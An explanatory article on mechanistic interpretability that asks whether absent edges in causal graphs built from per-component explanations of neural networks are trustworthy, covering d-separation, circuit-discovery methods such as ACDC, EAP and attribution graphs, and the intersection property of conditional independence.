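# Can missing edges be trusted in causal graphs built from local explanations of neural network components?

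## What does a missing edge in a graph of network components claim?

A neural network computes its output in steps, each of which combines numbers from the input or earlier steps using weights learned in training. Anyone with the weights can write down every multiplication, but people lack an account of the computation at a scale they can follow. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to provide one by working out what the internal parts of a trained network do and how they fit together.

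Much of this work studies a network one component at a time, where a component is a part of the network that the analyst treats as a single unit. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the usual choices: a single neuron (one number in a layer's output), an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), the whole output of a layer, or a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons). Neurons and heads are built into the network, but the analyst has to find directions with extra tools. A graph of these learned features therefore depends on the tool as well as on the network. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such graphs as hypotheses about the computation, which experiments then have to test.

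A local explanation accounts for one component's value as a function of a list of earlier components. Combining local explanations for many components gives an assembled graph, with a node for each component and an arrow to each explained component from every component on its list. A node's parents are the components with arrows pointing directly into it. People want these graphs for prediction and auditing. For instance, an auditor may ask whether the component that tracks a loan applicant's postcode has any route to the output. An answer of "no" rests entirely on arrows that are absent from the graph.

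### A network as a structural causal model

The mathematics behind such graphs comes from causal inference in statistics. A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each. In the form that Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives it, the equation for variable i is

xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, εᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the variable's parents and εᵢ for a disturbance, meaning everything relevant that the investigator has left out. Pearl takes the disturbances to be independent of one another.

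Neural networks fit this form easily. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small feedforward network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden layers and Y is the output. Only the input is random. It fully determines the hidden layers and the output, which complicates any attempt to recover the network's connections from statistics.

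An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value, leaves every other equation alone and recomputes the other variables. In a network, that can mean setting a neuron to zero or copying in the value it had on a different input. Interpretability researchers call such replacements ablation, whether the substitute is zero, an average or a value from another run. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate the smallest variables of a deep learning model with perfect precision, which nobody can do with an economy or the weather.

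For a concrete local explanation, take a neuron in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Every attention head and every feedforward block in a transformer adds its output to one shared vector, the residual stream, and later neurons take that vector as their input. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, use this to split a neuron's input z into separate contributions:

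z = (Σₛ cₛ⟨w, uₛ⟩) / Z + b

Here cₛ is the activation (the current value) of earlier component s, uₛ is the vector it adds to the stream, and w is the neuron's input weights. The dot product ⟨w, uₛ⟩ measures how well w and uₛ line up. Z is a normalising factor, the standard deviation of the whole stream, and b is a constant. The sum runs over everything earlier in the network.

They then score each earlier component by how much its contribution varies across text, keep the highest scorers and the word embeddings, and replace the rest with their average activations. They did this for every feedforward neuron in four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which are all small and openly available. With only 5% of the earlier components kept, ranking cases by the patched value still put an active case above an inactive one in more than nine pairs out of ten in most layers. The components kept form a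 local explanation of the neuron, and the other 95% become missing edges in a graph drawn from it.

### Present edges permit, missing edges rule out

Omitting an arrow from a causal graph makes a stronger claim than drawing one. An arrow from A to B means only that A is a possible argument of B's function, which may give A a large weight or almost none. Pearl's diagram of soil fumigants, eelworms and oat yields has no arrow from the eelworm population before treatment to the yield. The missing arrow represents the belief that early eelworms harm the crop only through later eelworms. Pearl calls such beliefs "negative causal assertions" and locates the diagram's assumptions in them. The post *Causal Diagrams* (2018) quotes Felix Elwert, who says that present arrows represent the analyst's ignorance and missing arrows represent "definitive claims of knowledge".

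The same asymmetry holds for probabilities. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is called complete. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) notes that a complete graph places no restriction on the joint distribution, which means that no data can contradict it. If a variable lacks arrows from some of its predecessors, the graph implies that the variable is independent of those predecessors given its parents, and data can contradict this.

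*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that intervening on a single neuron shows a causal link to all downstream neurons, so a graph of every real influence would reproduce the network's architecture. An assembled graph is informative only because somebody has left edges out.

One variable can still influence another indirectly when the edge between them is missing. *Enhancing Causal Effect Estimation with Diffusion-Generated Data* (2025) has a linear example in which variable 2 affects variable 4 both directly, with strength V₂₄, and through variable 3. The total effect is V₂₄ + V₂₃V₃₄. If the direct edge is missing, V₂₄ is zero, but variable 2 still affects variable 4 with strength V₂₃V₃₄. The auditor with the postcode question therefore needs every directed path to be absent, which requires many missing edges at once.

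### Three different claims

Someone who draws a graph with no edge from component A to a later component C may mean any of three things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The functional claim is that C's function never uses A. Geiger and colleagues define A as a parent of C if and only if there is some setting of all the other variables under which two values of A make C's function give different results. Checking typical settings is not enough to rule this out, because A is a functional parent even if it changes the result only under one combination of values that no real text would produce.

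By this standard, a transformer neuron has hardly any missing edges. Knittel and Pfister report that most of the dot products are close to zero, but the neuron still depends on components with small dot products. Even a component whose dot product is exactly zero generally shifts the neuron a little, because it changes the spread of the stream and therefore Z.

The weaker, interventional claim is that, on the inputs studied, changing A while keeping C's other inputs at their actual values doesn't change C. Let C = max(0, A + B − 10), and suppose that on the inputs studied A is 0 or 1 and B never exceeds 3. Then C is always zero, and switching A between 0 and 1 doesn't change it. A is still a functional parent, because setting it to 20 would make C positive. The interventional claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs and the replacement values. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic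 Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define a task as a subset of all possible inputs and study the network's behaviour on that subset. Asiaee asks evaluators to also declare the distribution of interventions. In one of his examples, the evaluator swaps each internal coordinate with probability p, and p = 0.1 tests a much weaker claim than p = 0.5.

Effects on individual inputs can also cancel in an average. If C = A × B and B is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, raising A by one raises C by one on half the inputs and lowers it by one on the rest. The average direct effect of A on C is zero, although A affects C on every input. A missing edge implies a zero direct effect, but according to *Enhancing Causal Effect Estimation*, the converse does not hold without further restrictions.

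Knittel and Pfister's omitted edges are a looser kind of interventional claim. Their test replaces all the omitted components together with averages, keeps Z at its ordinary value, and accepts a close match. They say the test establishes that the short list is sufficient but leaves causal necessity open. A component off the list may still affect the neuron slightly on ordinary text, and may change it a lot if the component is pushed far outside its usual range.

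The statistical claim is about recorded activations and involves no intervention. A and C are conditionally independent given a set of variables S if, once S is known, learning A does not improve the prediction of C: P(C | A, S) = P(C | S). *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) classifies conditional independence as an associational concept, meaning that it can be defined from the joint distribution alone. Influence and intervention are causal concepts, which cannot be defined from any distribution alone.

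Two small cases show that statistical independence and the absence of a causal effect can each occur without the other. Let A and B be independent fair coin flips, and let C be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. C is then 1 half the time whatever A is, so A and C are independent, yet flipping A flips C on every input. If the network is given different data, on which B is 1 nine times out of ten, C is 1 with probability 0.9 when A is 0 and 0.1 when A is 1. A and C are now dependent, although no weight has changed. This illustrates the remark in *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) that conditional independence belongs to a particular distribution and not to the graph. In the opposite case, A and C both copy the same word of the input, so they always match, but ablating A does not change C.

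The functional claim is the strongest. If C's function never uses A, then changing A alone cannot change C while C's own inputs stay fixed. If the disturbances are also independent, C is independent of A given all of C's functional parents. Neither of these weaker claims implies the functional one.

### Reading independences off a graph: d-separation

A whole graph implies more independences than its missing edges do individually, including some between distant nodes. D-separation is the rule for finding them in directed acyclic graphs, where no path along the arrows returns to its start. The rule uses three patterns.

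In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C through B. In a fork, A ← B → C, B affects both A and C. In both graphs, A and C vary together, but once B is known, A gives no further information about C. The chain and the fork therefore express the same independence, that of A and C given B, as Dawid's paper *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) sets out.

The collider, A → B ← C, behaves the opposite way. A and C are independent, but become dependent once we know B. If B is the sum of A and C and we know that B is 10, a high A implies a low C. Knowing a value computed from B has a similar effect, since it carries information about the sum.

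The general rule works on paths, where a path is any succession of arrows regardless of their directions. A set of nodes S blocks a path if either of these holds:

- some node on the path is in S and is not a collider on that path;
- some node on the path is a collider, and neither it nor any of its descendants is in S.

S d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them.

A graph with four components and the edges A → B, A → C, B → D and C → D has no edge between A and D or between B and C.

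Two chains run from A to D, one through B and one through C. Conditioning on B blocks only the first and conditioning on C blocks only the second, so A is independent of D given B and C together. B and C are connected by a fork at A and a collider at D. Conditioning on A blocks the fork, and the collider blocks its own path as long as D is not conditioned on, so B is independent of C given A. For each pair, only one of the four possible conditioning sets makes the pair independent. The graph implies these two independences and no others.

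Suppose B = A + U₁, C = A + U₂ and D = B + C + U₃, where the U terms are parts of the input that the graph leaves out. A and the U terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The correlation between B and C is 0.5. It falls to 0 given A, as the graph implies, but becomes −0.5 given both A and the collider D. An analyst who, to be thorough, conditions on everything available would find a strong dependence between B and C, which have no edge between them.

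### Sound and faithful graphs

A graph is sound for a distribution if every independence that d-separation finds in the graph holds in the distribution. In *Causal Networks*, which dates from 1988, Verma and Pearl (2013) call such a graph an I-map (independence map). If a structural causal model has independent disturbances, the graph whose edges follow its equations is always sound. Verma and Pearl also build sound graphs from a stratified protocol, which orders the variables and lists a set of predecessors for each one. Given that set, the variable is independent of its other predecessors.

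Adding edges to a sound graph keeps it sound, as long as they create no loop, because new links cannot deactivate a path. Verma and Pearl use this fact in a proof. Every old path is still there, and a collider that had a descendant in the conditioning set still has one. Extra edges can therefore only remove independences from the graph's list, and the ones that remain are still true. Adding A → D to the four-component graph leaves only the independence of B and C given A. Adding B → C as well makes the graph complete, so it claims no independences, which makes it sound for any distribution but useless to an auditor.

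Removing an edge adds independences to the list, and these may be false. If we delete C → D from the four-component graph, d-separation implies that C and D are independent given A, but in the numerical example their correlation given A is about 0.58. A single wrong deletion can also produce false independences between other pairs. Here, the smaller graph implies that A is independent of D given B alone, which is false because A still affects D through C.

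Conversely, a graph is faithful if every independence in the distribution shows up as a d-separation in the graph. (Interpretability researchers use "faithful" differently, to describe an explanation that matches what the model does.) Verma and Pearl call a graph that is both sound and faithful a perfect map.

Changing a sign is enough to break faithfulness. Suppose D = B − C + U₃ and the other equations stay the same. The contributions of A cancel, so D equals U₁ − U₂ + U₃, and A and D are independent with nothing held fixed. The graph does not imply this independence, because it has two open chains from A to D. It is still sound, since everything it does imply is true. But an analyst who took the observed independence as proof that A has no influence on D would be wrong. Even intervening on A alone would not change D, but if C is also fixed at a constant, D changes one for one with A.

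Soundness matters more than faithfulness to someone who relies on missing edges, because an unfaithful graph may hide a true independence, while an unsound one implies false ones. The useful target is a minimal I-map, Verma and Pearl's term for a sound graph that would become unsound if any edge were removed. Even a minimal I-map guarantees only the statistical claim. The chain A → B → C and its reversal C → B → A imply the same independence, so if one is sound for a set of activations, the other is too, even though only one follows the network's order of computation. Dawid calls it "a potentially dangerous move" to treat an arrow in such a graph as direct causal dependence, because the rules for reading independences from the graph don't justify it.

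## How are explanations of single components joined into one graph, and how do edges go missing?

Joining local explanations is easy because each one already lists the parents of one component. Every arrow points from an earlier step of the computation to a later one, so the joined graph cannot contain a loop. Keeping the lists short is harder, because a complete list for a transformer component would include almost everything that comes before it. The meaning of a missing edge depends on how the list was shortened.

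### The graph before anyone removes an edge

Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so later ones do not overwrite earlier ones. The first layer's output is still part of the sum at the twelfth layer, unless a component in between subtracts it, so the twelfth layer has a direct connection to the first. The software keeps only a running total, but Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many researchers count links between non-adjacent layers because the contributions add up.

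GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one feedforward block. Each head takes three inputs from the stream: a query and a key, which together determine which positions in the text it attends to, and a value, which is the information it moves. Counting these three inputs separately and the embeddings as a single source gives 32,491 edges.

The architecture rules out few kinds of edges. A later layer cannot feed an earlier one, heads in the same layer cannot feed each other because they run in parallel, and in a model like GPT-2 no information flows from a later word to an earlier one. Every other pair has an edge. If the dot product between an earlier component's output vector and a neuron's input weights were zero, the main part of their connection would disappear. But in GPT-2 Small, that dot product is a sum of 768 terms with arbitrary decimal values set by training, so it is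 practically never exactly zero.

How many edges are exactly absent also depends on what the analyst chooses as a node. If each node is the entire residual stream after a layer, the graph is a chain, because the stream after layer 5 depends on earlier layers only through the stream after layer 4. All edges that would skip a layer are then truly absent. An auditor can't use these absences to learn about a particular head, because the graph has no separate nodes for heads.

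An assembled graph with few edges is therefore mostly the work of the method that built it. An edge can be missing from one for four reasons:

- **The network has no such connection.** The architecture or an exactly zero weight rules the edge out on every input.
- **A test found no effect.** Somebody changed the signal along the edge and nothing happened, which is evidence about the inputs and replacement values in that test.
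- **The edge fell below a threshold.** It may have an effect, but the effect, or an estimate of it, was too small to make the cut.
- **The method could not represent the edge.** Nobody looked for it, so its absence is no evidence at all.

In the finished graph, all four look the same.

### Scoring edges and cutting the low scorers

The oldest automated approach looks for a circuit, a subgraph that accounts for one behaviour. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) requires a set of prompts that show the behaviour and a matching set of corrupted prompts that don't. One of their tasks gives GPT-2 Small a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. In the corrupted prompts, the first year doesn't rule out any ending.

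ACDC starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output:

1. It takes an edge from w to v and replaces the signal that w sends to v with the signal from the corrupted prompt. The signals from w to other components stay as they were, and every edge that the algorithm has already deleted stays corrupted.
2. It measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
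3. If deleting the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, the edge goes for good.

With G for the full model and H for the current subgraph, the condition for deleting an edge is

D(G ‖ H without w → v) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

On the task with the years, 68 edges survived, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC measures an edge's effect at the model's output, not at v. It will delete the edge from w to v even if w changes v a great deal, as long as nothing downstream of v affects this task. Suppose a component that tracks a loan applicant's postcode strongly drives one that estimates fraud risk, but fraud risk makes no difference to the output on the test prompts. ACDC would remove the edge between them. A missing edge in its graph therefore supports a weaker claim than the interventional one, that changing A leaves C unchanged. Missing edges also mix two of the four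 origins, because the finished graph does not distinguish an edge with no effect from one whose effect was just under τ.

Whether an edge is kept depends on other choices too. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order of testing a node's parents changed the result. They also ran ACDC on two tiny transformers that implement known programs, so the correct graph is known. ACDC did poorly when it used corrupted inputs as replacements, but it recovered the circuit perfectly at every threshold when it used zeros.

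ACDC has to run the model once for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the score of a single component as

score = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L/∂a

where a(x) is the component's activation on the clean prompt, a(x′) its activation on the corrupted one, and L a measure of performance on the task. For an edge from w to v, the first factor comes from w and the gradient is that of L with respect to v's input. The analyst then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top k.

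Because a gradient describes only small changes, EAP can miss a large effect. Suppose L is A − 5 when A is above 5 and zero otherwise, and that A is 3 on the clean prompt and 8 on the corrupted one. Replacing 3 with 8 raises L from 0 to 3. But the gradient at A = 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 5 × 0 = 0 and ranks it at the bottom. A variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points on the line between the two prompts. If the points are at A = 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the gradients are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, so the score is 5 × 0.6 = 3, which matches the actual change in L.

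EAP's scores are still rough. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they explained only about 27% of the variation in the true patching effects on one task, yet EAP recovers known circuits better than ACDC does, because a circuit requires only that the important edges rank near the top. This gives some reason to trust the edges in the graph, but much less reason to trust that the missing edges are unimportant. Those edges were left out because their estimated scores ranked below k-th place, and nobody intervened on them to check.

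EAP-IG remains the usual choice, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library of circuit-discovery methods, recommends it as the default. A variant called EAP-GP needs more compute and takes a different path between the prompts to avoid stretches where the gradient is flat. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared the two on a task in which the model has to work out which of two named people receives something. It scored each method on how well its circuits of different sizes reproduced the model's behaviour. In the normally trained model, EAP-IG scored 0.87 and EAP-GP scored −0.97.

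The same work examined how keeping only the top k edges can leave the circuit disconnected. An edge may be kept while the edges that would carry its signal to the output are dropped. When the researchers used a selection rule that keeps the circuit connected, EAP-IG's score on that task rose by 0.81. Evidently, some of the edges below the cut-off were needed for those above it to have any effect.

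Other successors give different graphs again. Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to switch off, finds circuits in GPT-2 with less than half as many edges as those of ACDC or EAP, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that they match the model's behaviour equally well. Many edges that one method draws can therefore be removed by another's standard. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid corrupted prompts because, they argue, these take a lot of work to write and the choice of them affects the circuit. Their method compares gradients across paraphrases of a prompt and ranks heads and feedforward weight matrices by how much they share in the directions those gradients have in common. For the task with two names, the top-ranked heads in GPT-2 Small all belonged to the known circuit. But the method does not score the connections between components,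 so the lack of an edge between two high-ranking components would give no information about whether they are connected.

Even a perfect test of every pair would miss some dependencies among three or more components, because an edge joins only two. *The Tangled Web They Weave* suppresses groups of neurons together to look for effects that may not appear when each is suppressed alone. In very small networks trained to sort points in a plane into quadrants, it found relations involving up to five neurons. Untrained networks had structures of similar size, so the trained networks may not have learned these relations, but a graph of pairwise edges cannot represent them either way.

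### Attribution graphs

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a graph of neurons hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI company Anthropic, instead builds its graphs, called attribution graphs, from learned features. Each graph covers one prompt and one predicted token (a word or part of a word) and takes five steps to make.

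1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network whose features replace the neurons of the feedforward blocks. A feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and stays at zero unless that input exceeds a threshold. When it is active, it adds to the reconstructed output of the feedforward block in its own layer and in every later one. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once.
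2. They swap the transcoder in for the feedforward blocks, which gives a "replacement model". With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts.
3. For the chosen prompt, they freeze the attention patterns (how much each position takes from each other position) and the normalising factors at the values they had in the original model. They also add back whatever each reconstruction got wrong, as a fixed "error". On this prompt the result, which they call the local replacement model, now gives exactly the original's output.
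4. With those parts frozen, the input to a feature t is a plain sum over earlier nodes s, in which each term is an edge: hₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ. Here aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ adds up every linear route from s to t, whether straight along the residual stream or through the frozen heads.
5. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output.

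Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and tens of thousands often remain after pruning. With the default settings, pruning typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. Most of the edges missing from a published attribution graph are therefore below a threshold. Others are missing because a feature was inactive. If the activation aₛ of a source feature s is zero on a prompt, all the edges out of s are zero for that prompt only, however large the weights are.

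The method also cannot draw two other groups of edges. The first group consists of influences through attention, where one component affects a later one by changing where a head attends. The method freezes attention patterns, so the graph omits these influences. Ameisen and colleagues give an example where the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output, and they suspect that its main contribution is to steer attention. A reader relying on the graph alone would conclude that the model nearly ignores the word. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, mention a later extension that also scores the interactions between queries and keys, but they say it does not usually yield simple attention circuits.

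The errors from step 3 are the other source of missing edges. Each error appears in the graph as a node with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, although it results from the same computation as the other nodes. Suppose a feedforward block outputs 3A, where A is the activation of an earlier feature, and the transcoder captures 2A of it. The error then equals A. On a prompt where A is 2, the block outputs 6, which the graph splits into 4 from a feature and a constant error of 2. If A is raised to 3, the real output is 9, but the graph predicts 6 + 2 = 8. The graph has no edge from A to the error node, even though a third of A's influence passes through that node.

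By d-separation, a node with no parents is independent of everything that is not its descendant. If the graph represented the model's behaviour across prompts, it would therefore imply that the error and A are independent, but in the example they have the same value.

Ameisen and colleagues state that matching the original model's output does not guarantee matching its mechanism. They checked their graphs by strengthening or weakening features in the original model. The responses were generally qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

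### A short list of inputs for every neuron

Knittel and Pfister stay with the network's own neurons and need no task, no corrupted prompts and no second network. The score by which they pick the parents of a neuron with input weights w is the variance of what each earlier component s contributes to its input:

R = ⟨w, uₛ⟩² × Var(cₛ/Z)

The squared dot product comes directly from the weights, and the variance of the activation comes from a sample of text. A component with a dot product of 0.1 and an activation standard deviation of 5 scores 0.25, so it outranks one with a dot product of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which scores 0.04.

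They computed the averages and variances on one part of a general text collection and tested the lists on another. In the first layer, even lists of 1% of the components were nearly enough, because the neurons there depend mostly on the embeddings. Choosing the components at random worked much worse. With a random 25%, the probability of ranking an active case above an inactive one fell to between 0.7 and 0.86, depending on the model.

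These edges are all missing because of a cut-off, which keeps a fixed share of the components rather than those with effects above a fixed size. So a neuron that depends on many components loses real inputs, and one that depends on few has irrelevant inputs added to its list. The score also gives little weight to rare events, which is a problem for an auditor looking for a hidden trigger. If a component fires on one token in 10,000 and then contributes 10 to the neuron's input, its contribution has a variance of about 0.01. This is less than the variance of either component above, although the component would dominate the neuron whenever it fired.

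The lists are short only relative to the number of candidate parents. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has roughly 43,000 candidates, counting earlier neurons and attention outputs, so a list of 5% still gives it more than 2,000 parents. The method explains only feedforward neurons, so if somebody joined the lists into a graph, the attention outputs would have no incoming edges, for the same reason that error nodes have none.

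Knittel and Pfister came close to testing the assembled graph by applying every neuron's list at once, in every layer, and measuring perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity barely changed at moderate sparsity. As the lists got shorter, it rose, and choosing parents separately for each neuron lost its advantage over keeping the components that vary most. That happened between 10% and 5% for the two smaller GPT-2 models, at around 15% for the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. So lists of 5%, which seemed adequate when tested one neuron at a time, were too short when applied together.

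### Causal discovery on recorded activations

Statisticians have long had algorithms that infer a causal graph from data when experiments are impossible. Two 2026 papers apply such algorithms to a language model's activations.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and thereby sets many of them to exactly zero. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts each component j from all earlier components i by choosing the coefficients that minimise

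‖xⱼ − Σᵢ Aᵢⱼxᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |Aᵢⱼ|

and draws an edge wherever Aᵢⱼ is not zero. The model's own order of computation fixes the direction of every edge. The data are activations from ordinary runs, averaged over the tokens of each prompt, so the method needs no interventions and no gradients of the model.

A zero here means i did not improve the linear prediction of j enough to outweigh the penalty, given the other predictors. Yin and colleagues say the penalty filters out weak dependencies, both those from real but small effects and those from components missing from the model. Some strong dependencies disappear too. If C = A² and A is symmetric around zero, the best linear coefficient is zero even though A completely determines C. Yin and colleagues argue that a true dependency will generally produce some linear association. A nonlinear version of the method did only slightly better on their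 benchmark and took 3.7 times as long.

That benchmark is InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose builders know the correct circuits. The paper reports errors for 16 synthetic networks, which have 53 true edges in total. The table below shows the share of edges missed, calculated from those counts. The runtimes also include one further task.

| Method | True edges missed per network | Share of true edges missed | False edges added per network | Mean runtime |
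|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 57% | 0.44 | 16.3 s |
| EAP-IG | 1.65 | 50% | 0.54 | 49.1 s |
| EAP | about 2.2 | 67% | 0.85 | 33.7 s |

CircuitLasso is faster than the gradient methods and about as accurate, which is the paper's main claim. But all three methods missed at least half of the true edges. Most of the absences in these graphs are probably still correct, since a network with two to eight true edges has many more pairs without one. Yin and colleagues count CircuitLasso's low rate of false edges in its favour because they think spurious edges generally do more harm in practice than missing ones. For somebody who relies on absences, missing edges do more harm, because they can make the graph false, while a sound graph stays sound if extra edges are added.

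They then apply the method to learned features in GPT-2 Small, with 32,768 features per layer and 8,551 sentences. Because there are more predictors than sentences, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the data perfectly without the penalty, so which coefficients are zero depends heavily on the penalty. Nobody knows the correct graph for these features. They present the result as a qualitative case study and point out false connections in it, such as one between words ending in "-self" and words for hunger and thirst, which they attribute to the words appearing in the same sentences. They also ablated features and edges and found that a small number of edges governed the prediction, but this is evidence only about the edges they kept.

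In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) let the algorithm find the order of the variables too. They use 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks. They record the residual stream at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, average it over each prompt, and train a small network to represent the average with 256 features, 13 of which are active at a time. For each benchmark, they take the 64 most frequently active features and fit a matrix W that predicts each feature linearly from the others. One penalty keeps W sparse, and another, tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64, is zero only if the graph has no loops. The three graphs have between 226 and 260 edges.

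All 64 features come from the same layer. The network that defines them computes them all from one vector, so no feature is an input to any other, although they do compete for the 13 active places. By the functional standard, the graph should therefore have no edges. The algorithm's edges show which features tend to occur together once the rest are accounted for, so a missing edge means that any such association between two features was too weak to survive the penalty. It cannot show that one feature does not influence the other inside GPT-2, because the method does not compare two stages of the computation.

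The paper's evaluation does not close this gap. Its Causal Fidelity Score compares the effect of setting a well-connected feature to zero with the effect of zeroing a random one, and the graphs scored 5.65, where 1 is chance. However, Meherab and colleagues calculate these effects inside the fitted linear model, not by intervening on GPT-2. The effect of feature i on feature j is just the activation of i times the weight Wᵢⱼ, so a feature with many outgoing edges will score highly whether or not those edges correspond to anything in GPT-2, and features with none produce no effect by definition.

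### Networks trained to have zeros

Every method so far starts from a network in which almost all the edges exist. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI change the network instead. They train transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually keep fewer entries as training proceeds, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in their sparsest models.

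Their nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and residual stream channels at the points where a component reads from or writes to the stream. An edge is a nonzero weight, so a missing edge is a weight stored as zero in the model. The edge is therefore missing on every input, and no experiment is needed to establish this.

Sparse weights also mean that a component doesn't feed directly into every later one. In a residual stream with 2,000 channels, an early neuron might write to four and a later neuron might read from four. If training picked those channels at random, the chance that the two neurons shared any would be below 1%, whereas in a dense network they share all 2,000. Most pairs of neurons then have no direct connection through the weights, but they can still affect each other through intermediate neurons and, in a GPT-2-style design, through the normalising factor.

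To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues delete as many nodes as they can while the model still performs well, fixing each deleted node at its average activation. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. One of the sparse model's circuits, which chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so 32 of their edges exist in the weights but are missing from the circuit. Those absences depend on the task and on the use of averages as replacements, as they would in a dense model. Only edges with zero weight are absent regardless of either choice, and readers need the weights to tell the two kinds of missing edge apart in a diagram of the circuit.

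The remaining edges are also easier to check. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. Some circuits are still hard to trace. In one that counts how deeply a list is nested, the six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could make progress on tracing it without data from the task.

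Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They have tried to extend the benefits of sparse models to existing dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. In two early experiments, changing a feature in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model moved the dense model's output in the expected direction. However, the bridges are approximate, so a zero weight in the sparse model does not establish that the dense model lacks the corresponding connection.

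## Why can correct local explanations add up to a false graph?

A joined graph can be false even when every local explanation in it is correct. When a local explanation leaves out component A, A adds nothing once we know certain other components. The joined graph shows that the arrow from A is missing, but not which components made A unnecessary. If the graph also leaves out those components, it implies an independence that nobody tested.

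Examples with single bits show how correct local explanations can add up to a false graph, and mutual information measures the size of the error. Mutual information is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. It is 0 for two independent variables and 1 for two copies of the same fair coin flip.

### Two copies that make each other unnecessary

Suppose U, V and W are the same fair bit, with U and V computed before W. V determines W, so W is independent of U given V. For the same reason, W is independent of V given U. Either statement justifies deleting one arrow into W. But if an analyst deletes both, W has no parents, and the graph implies that W is independent of U and V together. In fact, U and V together share 1 bit of information with W, which is all of W's entropy.

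The analyst has relied on the intersection property. Under this rule, if W is independent of U given V, and independent of V given U, then W is independent of the pair (U, V). Verma and Pearl list it as a property of strictly positive distributions, in which every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

1. The first independence means that P(w | u, v) = P(w | v), and the second that P(w | u, v) = P(w | u). So P(w | v) = P(w | u) for every pair of values u and v that can occur together.
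2. If every pair can occur, we can hold u fixed and vary v. The right-hand side stays the same, so P(w | v) is the same for every v and must equal P(w).
3. Therefore P(w | u, v) = P(w), which is the joint independence.

When U and V are copies, only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. Step 1 still gives P(w | V = 0) = P(w | U = 0) and P(w | V = 1) = P(w | U = 1). Step 2 can't link these two equations, because that requires a pair such as U = 0 and V = 1, which never occurs.

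The proof needs only a weaker condition than strict positivity, which is described in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025). Each value of U and each value of V is drawn as a point, with a line between any two values that can occur together. If the lines connect all the points, the property holds whatever W is. When U and V are bits, it is enough that three of their four pairs of values can occur.

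*On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) proves a similar result for continuous variables, and its counterexample shows that U and V need not be copies. U lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and V is U plus noise of at most 0.3. W is 10 if V is positive and 0 if V is negative, plus its own noise. U and V always have the same sign, and W depends on them only through that sign, so once either is known, the other adds no information about W. Two neurons that both respond to French text, each with its own noise, could be related to a later component in the same way.

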